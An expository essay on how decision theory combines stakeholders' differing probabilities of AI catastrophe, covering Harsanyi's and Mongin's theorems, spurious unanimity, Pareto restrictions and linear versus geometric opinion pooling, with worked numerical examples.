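# Combining stakeholders' forecasts of AI risk when their starting beliefs differ and evidence keeps arriving

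## The problem: different starting beliefs, one decision, and evidence still to come

People who make decisions about advanced artificial intelligence disagree widely about how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts on the institute's standing panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

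Amodei and the panel answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines the panel's catastrophe as one that AI directly causes and that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In Axios' report, Amodei named neither an outcome nor a date. His interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", or "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that speakers use the term for human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) contrasts such numbers with the practice of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who ties each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Without those, one person could consistently hold both figures, giving 2% to mass death by 2050 and 25% to some broader, undated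 failure.

Better definitions would not remove the disagreement. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, all participants forecast the probability of the same event, an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Two disciplines bear on how people with different starting beliefs should choose a policy together. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective choice, and Bayesian statistics studies how to revise probabilities as evidence comes in. Economists call the overlap Bayesian social aggregation. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes the field's aim as collective decisions that are both rational and democratic. Those two demands fit together well only when everyone holds the same probabilities.

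### Probabilities, values and preferences over policies

Suppose a government is considering whether to require a licence to train the largest AI models. Its advisers may disagree about how probable a catastrophe is with and without the licence. They may also disagree about values, such as how long a delay in useful medicines they would accept for a given cut in risk. Their policy preferences depend on both. One adviser may support the licence because she thinks a catastrophe is likely, while another thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but supports the licence because he sees little value in getting products faster.

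A group can try to combine any of these, and the choice matters. A forecasting panel that publishes a median combines only probabilities, while a committee that votes on the licence combines preferences. Nobody can tell from the vote what probability the committee as a body assigns to catastrophe, so nobody can work out how it should react to the next incident.

Pivato and Tchouante treat the group's beliefs as an epistemic problem and its measure of welfare as an ethical one, and they see no reason why a single theorem should solve both. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) addresses the two together and sets a stricter standard. It requires the group's preferences to follow expected utility at any given time (static rationality) and to evolve by Bayesian updating (dynamic rationality). A group can be statically rational without being dynamically rational. That is a serious worry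 for AI policy, where incidents and new models arrive every month.

### Acts, expected utility and the planner

Decision theorists describe a policy as an act, meaning a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The states cover everything that affects the outcome and isn't yet known. The licence leads to one outcome if AI development is on a dangerous course and to another if it isn't.

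Under subjective expected utility, the theory that Leonard Savage set out in 1954, a person attaches a probability p(s) to each state s and a utility u(x), a number for how much she values it, to each outcome x. She then values an act a at

V(a) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(a(s))

and chooses the act with the highest value. The probabilities are her own. Savage's framework leaves room for two rational people to hold different ones.

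Suppose a safeguard reduces utility by c whatever happens and prevents a loss of L if development is dangerous. Someone who assigns probability p to danger expects to gain pL − c from the safeguard, so she wants it whenever p is above c/L. If L is 50 times c, her threshold is 2%.

Not everyone accepts that one number can express a belief about AI catastrophe. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Pivato and Tchouante accommodate people with such doubts by giving each of them a set of probabilities. Most of the theory still uses single numbers, which are easier to follow and already hard to combine.

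The planner is whoever must turn the stakeholders' beliefs and preferences into one decision, whether a minister, a committee or a voting rule. Theorists usually hold the planner to the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if everyone, judging by their own present beliefs, prefers one act to another, the planner must too. "Ex ante" means before anyone learns the true state. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) uses a version in which the planner must also favour a change that at least one person wants and nobody opposes. The principle is hard to reject because a planner who overrules every stakeholder cannot give them the usual justification, that somebody else's interests weighed more.

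### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed how much follows from the Pareto principle when people agree on the probabilities. He considered lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability, and supposed that the planner and every individual rank lotteries by expected utility. If the planner also obeys the Pareto principle, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Mongin (1994) gives the compact form:

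u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is the weight on it, and b is a constant that affects no choice.

Mongin's statement uses only the indifference part of the principle, that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. The planner's valuation of a lottery can then depend only on the individuals' expected utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each individual values the coin toss halfway between her values for the two lotteries, and so does the planner, who also follows expected utility. The same reasoning applies to a coin with any bias, with the average weighted by the coin's probabilities. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities plus a constant. If we add the strict-preference part of the principle, the weights can always be chosen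 to be non-negative.

Choosing the weights is a separate matter. Doubling all of one person's utility numbers doesn't change her choices, but her weight must then halve to keep the planner's choices the same. Setting the weights therefore means judging how much an outcome matters to one person compared with another. Economists still argue over whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total welfare. Mongin and Pivato call that reading controversial and cite objections by Amartya Sen, though Mongin argues that at least one of Sen's major objections now has an answer.

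Harsanyi's individuals all face the same lotteries, which Mongin and Pivato observe amounts to imposing identical probabilities on the individuals and on society. This assumption is easy to miss, but it is the one that matters most for AI risk. With shared probabilities, the planner gets the same total whether she adds up everyone's utilities and then takes the expectation, or takes each person's expectation and then adds. When people's probabilities differ, the two procedures can give different totals, and Pivato and Tchouante credit Philippe Mongin with proving in 1995 that the theorem then no longer holds. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, proposes one repair that relies on evidence still to come, deriving a utilitarian planner from a Pareto principle that covers only the long run.

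### Ann, Ben and a warning incident

Ann and Ben are fictional advisers to the same planner, and all their numbers are fictional too. Let H be the hypothesis that AI development follows a dangerous course. Ann gives H a probability of 20% and Ben gives it 1%. These are their priors, their probabilities before the evidence under discussion arrives.

The evidence, E, is a warning incident, such as an AI system slipping out of its developers' control and doing limited damage before they stop it. Ann and Ben agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable the incident is if a given hypothesis is true. If H is true, E has a probability of 0.6, written P(E|H) = 0.6. If H is false, an incident is still possible but less likely, with P(E|not-H) = 0.2.

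Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, here 0.6/0.2 = 3. The incident therefore triples anyone's odds on H, whatever they were.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of H | 20% | 1% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 99 |
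| Odds after E | 3 to 4 | 3 to 99 |
| Probability of H after E | 42.9% | 2.9% |

Ann and Ben saw the same incident and read it the same way, but the gap between their forecasts grew from 19 percentage points to 40. Neither has made a mistake. Both tripled their odds, which raised Ann's forecast by almost 23 points and Ben's by less than two, so Ben may wrongly look stubborn to Ann.

The incident triples both Ann's and Ben's odds, so Ann's remain 24.75 times Ben's, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 19 to about 40 percentage points. That wider gap affects which safeguards they disagree about. If they value all the outcomes alike, then before the incident they disagree about every safeguard whose threshold c/L, its cost divided by the loss it prevents, lies between 1% and 20%. After the incident, they disagree about every safeguard with a threshold between 2.9% and 42.9%. The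 incident therefore ends their disagreement over a safeguard with a threshold of 2%, which Ben now supports, and starts one over a safeguard with a threshold of 30%, which neither wanted before and Ann now supports.

A period without an incident would have narrowed the gap between Ann's and Ben's forecasts. The probability of no incident is 0.4 under H and 0.8 under not-H, so the likelihood ratio is one half. Ann's forecast would have fallen to 11.1% and Ben's to 0.5%, less than 11 points apart.

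### Different priors or different information

Ann may be at 20% and Ben at 1% because they started with different beliefs, even though they know the same facts. Or both may have started at 1%, and Ann has since seen evidence that Ben has not. In that case, her evidence must have multiplied her odds by 24.75, almost as much as three independent incidents as strong as E would.

The planner should treat these cases differently. If Ann holds evidence that strong, she can show it to Ben, and he will also arrive at 20% if he accepts her likelihoods. Averaging their forecasts would discard part of what Ann knows. But if they have the same facts and different priors, exchanging documents would leave their odds apart by the same factor.

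Forecasters can also agree while holding different private information. Suppose two analysts both start at 1%, and each privately learns of a different incident. Each incident multiplies the odds of H by three, as E does, and the two are independent given whether H is true. Both analysts move to 2.9%, so a planner who compares their forecasts sees no disagreement. But together the incidents multiply the odds by nine, which raises the probability to 8.3%. Mongin and Pivato use the term "complementary ignorance" for cases like this, where people agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows.

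Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves a result that seems to offer a way to tell the cases apart. Suppose two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people rely on quite different information. So if Ann's 20% and Ben's 1% are common knowledge and they still hold them, different information cannot fully explain their disagreement.

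For real people, the test is weaker than it looks. Aumann's proof assumes that everyone shares a prior, an assumption he later explained by writing that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Lederman quotes that line in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* and objects that the usual argument for the assumption doesn't establish everything the proof needs. At most, it gives a reason to think that rational people update from a common prior, but not that they know what that prior is, let alone that this is common knowledge among them. A long public disagreement over AI risk is therefore some evidence of different priors, but well short of proof.

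A stated forecast does not show whether it is a prior or an updated probability, and Mongin and Pivato argue that the line between the two is partly a convention. Ben's 1% is his prior with respect to this incident, but it is also the result of everything he read last year. Mongin and Pivato think it more useful to ask whether the planner can recover the information behind a stated probability. The planner can partly do this for Amodei and the expert panel. As the head of an AI laboratory, Amodei can see unreleased models that most outside experts cannot. The planner could ask him what he has seen, show it to the panel, and ask everyone the same precisely worded question. If their answers still differed widely, the planner would have good reason to suspect that different priors were the cause.

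## Why a unanimous preference can mislead when beliefs differ

Suppose Ann and Ben have shared everything they know, and Ann still gives H a probability of 20% while Ben gives it 1%. The planner can't tell whose prior is right. The ex ante Pareto principle requires her to act on the policies they both support, but their joint support can be a poor guide, as a simple bet shows.

### A bet that Ann and Ben both want

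In the bet, Ann gains 9 units of utility if H is true and loses 1 if it is false. Ben loses 9 if H is true and gains 1 if it is false. Each also loses a further 0.1 units either way for taking the bet.

| | H true | H false | Expected gain by own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +8.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 × 8.9 − 0.8 × 1.1 = +0.9 |
| Ben | −9.1 | +0.9 | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 9.1 = +0.8 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | |

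Both want to bet, so under the Pareto principle the planner must want them to. But their utilities sum to −0.2 whether or not H is true, so a planner who weighs them equally can see that the bet is a loss without having any view about AI. Both would still want to bet after the warning incident from the previous section, which would raise Ann's expected gain to about 3.2 and cut Ben's to about 0.6.

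A policy can have the same structure. For example, a bill might give an AI regulator sweeping new powers if development turns out to be dangerous, and abolish the regulator if it doesn't. Ann always wants more regulation and Ben always wants less. Suppose Ann gains 9 from the new powers and loses 1 from abolition, while Ben loses 9 from the new powers and gains 1 from abolition, and each also loses 0.1 to running the scheme. The bill is then the same bet. Ann recommends it because she takes the danger seriously, and Ben because he is almost sure the regulator will be abolished.

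Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997. People share a preference but not the reasons for it, because their differences in belief and in interest cancel out. His example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, while the others want it because they expect that way of life to continue unchanged.

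Agreement on procedures can be spurious too. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule for deciding it, because each camp believes more than two-thirds of voters are on its side.

Mongin argues that a preference alone gives the planner no reason to act. She has to consider the beliefs and values behind it, and in the bridge case those conflict. He concludes only that the agreement is no argument for building the bridge, not that she should oppose it.

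Mongin shows that, in Savage's framework, infinitely many such cases arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to an event and have opposite tastes over some pair of outcomes. Ann and Ben both think H is unlikely, but with a roulette wheel we can construct an event that Ann thinks is more likely than not and Ben doesn't. Let E* be the event that H is true, or that H is false and the ball lands in a section covering 45% of the wheel. Ann gives E* a probability of 56% and Ben gives it 45.6%. Suppose Ann prefers outcome x to outcome y and Ben prefers y to x. Both would choose "x if E*, otherwise y" over "y if E*, otherwise x", since each thinks the first option is more likely to give them the outcome they prefer.

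### Why the planner cannot satisfy everyone

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied groups that form one belief and one set of values and then maximise expected utility. They assumed that the group's belief depends only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief that all its members hold, and that its choices are always Pareto optimal. They proved that only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet all these conditions.

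Mongin's 1995 theorem assumes that the planner and every individual satisfy Savage's axioms and that the planner obeys the Pareto principle. It also assumes some technical conditions, which ensure that people's beliefs and tastes are diverse enough. It doesn't require the planner to combine beliefs and values separately. Under weak Pareto, which covers only unanimous strict preferences, the planner's probabilities or utilities must match those of one individual. Under strong Pareto, which also covers unanimous indifference and changes that some people want and nobody opposes, no planner can meet the conditions.

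Two safeguards show where the conflict comes from. The first lowers Ann's utility by 1, prevents a loss of 10 to her if H is true, and doesn't affect Ben. Ann wants it because she puts the probability of H at 20%, above the 10% at which it becomes worthwhile. Ben is indifferent, so under strong Pareto the planner must want it too. Since only Ann's utility is at stake, this requires the planner's probability of H to be above 10%. The second safeguard has the same effects on Ben and none on Ann. Ben rejects it because he puts the probability of H at 1%, and Ann is indifferent, so the planner must reject it too. This requires the planner's probability of H to be below 10%, which contradicts the first requirement. Under weak Pareto the planner can avoid the contradiction by giving Ben's utility no weight and adopting Ann's 20%, but that makes Ann a dictator.

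The argument depends on there being outcomes that matter to one person but not to the other. If Ann and Ben had identical utilities, the planner could use any probability from 1% to 20% without overruling a unanimous preference. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin accordingly makes an exception to the strong-Pareto result for people with identical probabilities or identical utilities. A planner whose advisers differ only about the facts has a much easier task than one whose advisers also want different things.

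Mongin also examined whether the impossibility depends on assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. That assumption is doubtful for disasters, since money may be worth much less to a person if the disaster kills her. If the value of an outcome can vary freely with the state, the impossibility disappears. But then nobody can infer a person's probabilities from her choices, because a strong preference for insurance against H might mean that she thinks H is likely or that she values money more if H is true. When Mongin restored enough structure to identify the probabilities, he found impossibility results again, though only under stronger technical assumptions.

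A planner cannot be fully rational and also fully satisfy the Pareto principle, and Mongin reports that most writers would give up the Pareto principle. Several economists have tried to give up only part of it.

### Counting agreement only where probabilities match

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) begin *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. With these values, a man prefers to duel if he is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure of winning, and each is at least 85% sure. They can't both be right, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse the duel just because both men want it.

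Their restricted Pareto condition covers only what they call lotteries, which are acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be too. The bet between Ann and Ben isn't a lottery, because they disagree about the probability of each outcome, so the planner is free to reject it.

This modest condition holds exactly when the planner's utility is a linear combination of the individuals' utilities and her probability is a linear combination of their probabilities. The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again, since everyone agrees on the probabilities in a lottery. For probabilities, suppose everyone considers an event as likely as not. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The planner must be indifferent as well, so she also gives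 the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues prove that her probability for any event can depend only on the individuals' probabilities for it, and that the dependence must be linear.

The combination is usually a linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of the individuals' probabilities. With equal weights, the planner would assign H a probability of 10.5%. But the theorem only guarantees that the belief weights sum to one. Without further conditions, some weights can be negative, or one person can be a dictator with all the weight. A linear pool also fits badly with Bayesian updating, which is why Dietrich averages beliefs geometrically.

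*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes another way to restrict the principle, in which the planner respects unanimity only where people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Danan and colleagues proposed this condition in 2016. In their model, each person has a set of probabilities instead of one. The planner again adds up utilities, and every probability in her set must be a weighted average of probabilities from the individuals' sets.

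### Asking whether one belief could justify the agreement

Restricted Pareto leaves out many agreements that look sound. For example, a computer scientist needs $1 million to start a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own money. An investor puts it at 30% and offers the million for half the profit. They disagree about the probabilities, so the deal isn't a lottery, but it makes sense to both of them at any probability from 30% to 90%.

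Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use this example to motivate a test that lets such deals through. The test requires that everyone affected by a change prefer it under their own beliefs, and that there be some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Ann and Ben's bet fails because Ann gains in expectation only if the probability of H is above 11%, and Ben only if it is below 9%, so at any shared probability at least one of them would refuse.

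An advantage of the test is that a planner who knows everyone's utilities can look for a suitable shared belief without knowing what anyone believes. The shared belief may lie outside the range of the individuals' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if each person may be wrong, all of them may be.

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, thinks the no-betting test allows too much. In his example, two people plan to buy a pillow and bet on whether it contains feathers or polyester. They agree that there is a 10% chance that it is a valuable limited edition filled with goose down, in which case they would resell it and both profit. The deal passes the test because both would want it if they gave the limited edition a 70% chance. But at the 10% they agree on, no shared belief about the other fillings makes the deal good for both. Qu would therefore accept only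 shared beliefs that keep the probabilities everyone already agrees on. To apply this stricter test, the planner must know people's beliefs after all.

A more basic limitation for a government is that the no-betting test can confirm or reject an agreement people have already reached, but it doesn't rank the options they disagree about. If Ann wants a licensing rule and Ben doesn't, the test can't help the government decide whether to adopt it.

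Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, do get a complete ranking. Their belief-proof Pareto condition counts a unanimous preference only if it holds under every belief that society can consider reasonable. If the planner regards everything from 1% to 20% as reasonable, Ann would no longer support the bet at 1%, and Ben would no longer support it at 20%. They prove that the condition is equivalent to combining utilities and beliefs separately, each as a weighted average with non-negative weights, so the planner ends up with a linear pool again. Somebody also has to decide which beliefs are reasonable, which is hard when the dispute is over whether 20% or 0.12% is a sensible probability of existential catastrophe.

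### Complementary ignorance

All three repairs are meant to catch conflicting beliefs, but they offer little protection against complementary ignorance, the problem of the two analysts in the previous section. Pivato and Tchouante give an example with three states, r, s and t, with prior probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49.

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, run a monitoring system together, and its alarm goes off. In state r the cause is a fault in North's equipment, in state t it is a fault in South's equipment, and in state s the AI model has misbehaved. Repairing the equipment is worth 100 in r and t and 0 in s. Withdrawing the model is worth 100 in s and 0 in r and t.

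South's auditor checks South's equipment and finds no fault, so she knows that the state is r or s. North's auditor checks North's equipment and also finds no fault, so he knows that the state is s or t. Neither tells the other what they found.

| | r | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| South's auditor, after ruling out t | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| North's auditor, after ruling out r | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
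| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Each auditor expects 96 from repairing the equipment and 4 from withdrawing the model, so both recommend repairs. But together they have ruled out both r and t, so the model has misbehaved and repairs are worthless.

The auditors want the same things and agree that the alarm is 96% likely to be an equipment fault, so restricted Pareto applies and the planner must choose repairs. The no-betting test doesn't rule out this choice, because a shared belief that gives s only 4% would justify it. The belief-proof condition leads to a weighted average of the auditors' beliefs, which also gives s 4% because both auditors do.

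Geometric averaging would get this case right, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that it isn't vulnerable to examples of this kind. Multiplying the auditors' probabilities gives zero for r and for t, so after rescaling all the probability goes to s. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows the auditors' beliefs in enough detail to apply restricted Pareto can already see what each has ruled out, and could pool the information directly. That works here because the table contains zeros. A planner who has only the two analysts' forecasts of 2.9% can't tell whether they come from the same incident or from two different ones.

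Mongin gives a related example in which an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Anyone who draws a white ball will think it is probably the only white ball drawn, and so that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both people report that the number is probably odd, an observer can infer that both drew white. The number is then two, so she should reject what they agree on. But if the two hear each other's reports, each can make the same inference and correct the mistake. Similarly, a planner can ask her advisers to discuss their views with each other before she counts their agreement as evidence.

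### People who are unsure of their own probabilities

The impossibility theorems give everyone one exact probability, but few people would insist on exactly 20% or exactly 1% for a dangerous course of AI development. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that allowing for inexact probabilities does little to avoid the impossibility.

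Danan and colleagues had already studied people who hold a set of probabilities and prefer one act to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. They found that the planner can satisfy the full Pareto principle only if the sets overlap. That seems achievable, since Ann might concede that Ben's 1% is possible and Ben might concede the same about Ann's 20%.

Nakamura lets people regard some of these probabilities as more plausible than others. Each person i has a function cᵢ(p) that is zero for the probabilities she finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. She ranks act f at least as high as act g if, under every p, f's expected utility plus cᵢ(p) is at least g's expected utility. An implausible probability can therefore prevent this ranking only when g has a large advantage under it. Nakamura also assumes that for each person there are two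 outcomes whose difference matters only to her.

He proves that under the full Pareto principle the planner's utility is again a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with weights aᵢ, and that the planner's own function must satisfy

c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p) for every person i and every p.

The planner must find some probability most plausible, so c₀ must be zero at that probability. There, cᵢ must also be zero for everyone with a positive weight. So if Ann finds 20% most plausible and Ben finds 1% most plausible, the planner has to ignore one of them, even though each accepts that the other could be right. Even a very small difference between their most plausible values has this effect. Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable weakening of the Pareto principle would avoid the problem.

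### The case for respecting people's own judgement

Defenders of the full Pareto principle can reply that nobody has shown Ann or Ben to be mistaken. If Ann and Ben know each other's views and still want their bet, a planner who stops them substitutes her judgement for theirs on a matter that affects only them. Qu describes this as economists' long-standing attitude to free trade, that a democratic society has no business denying traders what they both want. He criticises some stricter tests because they would block many more trades and might depress economic activity.

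How troubling the bet is depends largely on whether beliefs are like tastes. When two people trade an apple for a banana, both can be better off and neither has to be wrong about anything. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler think probabilities are different, even though nobody can measure them objectively, because people argue about them and try to change each other's minds. Someone who sees 20% and 1% as rival estimates of the same thing will find the bet much more troubling than someone who sees them as two people's attitudes to risk.

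The planner could also keep the full principle and drop the requirement of a single belief. She might add up each person's expected gain as that person calculates it, which puts the value of the bet at +1.7. Mongin accepts that we can't simply assume a planner should be rational in the same way as an individual. But this planner would recommend a bet on which Ann and Ben are certain to lose 0.2 between them. Like the committee that only votes, she would also have no probability of H to revise.

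Mongin allows for the democratic argument by distinguishing what people prefer from what they decide. He doesn't think spurious unanimity undermines the people's right to decide. If a legislature voted unanimously for the regulator bill, officials would have good reason to carry it out even if the members voted for it on contradictory grounds. But the officials shouldn't treat the vote as evidence that the bill will do any good.

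The case for respecting people's own judgement is strongest when the people who agree also bear the consequences. Ann and Ben can consent to a bet with their own money, but they can't consent to an AI policy on behalf of everyone who would suffer if it failed. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler note that decisions about nuclear power or war can't be left to individual trades, because somebody has to make them for the whole country.

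A planner who doesn't want to overrule her advisers can ask them to deliberate first. *Deliberative Democracy and Utilitarianism* (Billot and Qu, 2022) models deliberation as a series of meetings in which each person replaces her belief with a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, giving more weight to those she trusts more. The group reaches a consensus as long as everyone keeps some, but not total, confidence in her own view. The same process can make their utilities converge. However, people in the model change their beliefs because they trust each other, not because they have learned anything about AI, and the probability they settle on depends on the kind of average they use.

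## Averaging probabilities, and what new evidence does to the average

A planner who can't tell whether Ann or Ben is right may average their probabilities, but she has to choose which kind of average to use. With equal weights, one common method gives a probability of 10.5% for H and another gives 4.8%. The two averages also change differently when the warning incident happens.

### Linear and geometric pools

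The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average. If person i gives event A the probability pᵢ(A) and has weight wᵢ, the planner's probability is

P(A) = w₁p₁(A) + w₂p₂(A) + … + wₙpₙ(A)

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Restricted Pareto led to this rule in the previous section, and Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives the equal-weight version from a related condition.

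The geometric pool multiplies instead of adding. For each state s, the planner's probability is

P(s) = C × p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ

where C is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the states sum to one. For a yes-or-no question such as H, this amounts to a weighted geometric average of the odds. Ann's odds are 1 to 4 and Ben's are 1 to 99, so with equal weights the planner takes the square root of 1/4 × 1/99. That is about 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.8%.

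Very low forecasts lower the geometric pool much more than the linear pool. If Ben cut his forecast from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool would fall only from 10.5% to 10.0%, but the geometric pool would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%. The gap between the pools is also large for real forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Weighting the groups equally gives a linear pool of 10.1% and a geometric pool of 1.7%. A planner who adopts a safeguard only when the probability is above 5% would therefore adopt it using the linear pool but not the geometric pool.

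### What each average keeps and loses

*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) compares such rules against a list of properties that a planner might want. The linear pool does well on the simplest ones. If every adviser gives an event 10%, so does the planner. Her probability always stays within the range of her advisers' probabilities, and she can calculate it from their probabilities for that event alone. Linear pools are the only rules that both preserve agreement on each event and let her calculate each event's probability separately in this way.

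The geometric pool has none of these properties in general. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One assigns 9% to deliberate misuse and 1% to loss of control, and the other reverses those figures. A planner who pools only their totals for catastrophe gets 10%. If she pools all three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe), each kind of catastrophe gets 3.1%, and the total drops to 6.25%. Her forecast depends on how finely she divides the outcomes, and it can contradict a probability both experts agree on.

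The linear pool doesn't generally preserve agreement that two events are independent. Suppose Ann gives each of two laboratories a 20% chance of a serious accident, Ben gives each 1%, and both consider the accidents independent. The planner's linear pool gives each laboratory 10.5%. For accidents at both, it averages Ann's 4% and Ben's 0.01% to get 2%, almost twice what independence would imply. After an accident at the first laboratory, she would therefore put the chance of one at the second at 19%, although neither adviser would change their forecast for the second. The geometric pool keeps the accidents independent in this example, but Elkin and Pettigrew point out that it doesn't do so in every case.

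The linear pool has a guarantee of accuracy that the geometric pool lacks. The squared error of a forecast of H is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. The squared error of an equal-weight linear pool equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts. Whatever the truth is, a planner who uses the pool therefore does better than she would on average by picking an adviser at random.

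| | Squared error if H is true | Squared error if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Ann's and Ben's errors | 0.810 | 0.020 |
| Linear pool (10.5%) | 0.801 | 0.011 |
| Geometric pool (4.8%) | 0.907 | 0.002 |

The geometric pool does best if H is false, but if H is true it does worse than a randomly chosen adviser. However, the linear pool beats the random choice by only 0.009. A planner worried about a catastrophe might reasonably care more about which of the two errors she can tolerate.

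Elkin and Pettigrew also describe a problem with the linear pool for a planner who has no views of her own. Suppose she would adopt Ann's forecast if she heard only from Ann, Ben's if she heard only from Ben, and the average if she heard from both. When she hears Ann's 20%, she must expect Ben's forecast to be 20% on average too. Otherwise she would already expect hearing from Ben to move her away from 20%. The same must be true if she hears from Ben first. Both conditions can hold only if she is certain that Ann and Ben will agree, and then she doesn't need an average. A planner who expects disagreement therefore can't treat the linear pool as the result of learning both forecasts. Many other pools have the same problem.

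### When the incident happens

The planner can account for the warning incident E in two ways. She can average Ann's and Ben's priors and then update the average by Bayes' rule, or she can let Ann and Ben update separately and then average their new forecasts.

| Equal weights | Before E | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.5% | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| Geometric pool | 4.8% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

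The three-point gap in the linear pool can change a decision. Suppose the planner is writing a contingency plan that could include a safeguard with a threshold of 25%. Before any incident, she calculates that one would raise her probability from 10.5% to 26.0%, so she includes the safeguard. The incident then happens, and Ann and Ben give her new forecasts, which average 22.9%. She drops the safeguard, even though this is the incident she had planned for.

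Someone could make money by trading with her. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if H is true. Before any incident, she will agree to buy the ticket for $26 if an incident happens. After an incident, she values the ticket at $22.90, so she will sell it back for $23. She loses $3 whenever an incident happens, and the other party can add a suitable side bet on whether one happens so that she loses a little either way.

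Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if both procedures always give the same answer. The RAND paper *Externally Bayesian Groups* states as an axiom that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a 1964 result of Madansky's, which shows that a linear pool can guarantee this only if one person has all the weight. When two people share the weight, the two answers match only if they agree on the probability of the evidence, or on the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Ann and Ben agree on neither, because they accept the same likelihoods but Ann thinks H is more probable. She therefore also thinks incidents are more likely. Her probability for E is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%, while Ben's is 20.4%.

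The planner can make the linear answers match by changing the weights. A formula that Elkin and Pettigrew credit to Raiffa multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. From equal weights, Ann's becomes

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.204) = 0.579

and 0.579 × 42.9% + 0.421 × 2.9% is 26.0%, the same as updating the original pool. If the period had passed without an incident, Ann's weight would have fallen to 0.475, because Ben gave that outcome a higher probability than she did.

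The geometric pool needs no such adjustment. The incident triples both Ann's and Ben's odds, so the geometric average of their odds also triples. This holds for any weights that sum to one. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, no other formula passes the test when group members share a likelihood for the data.

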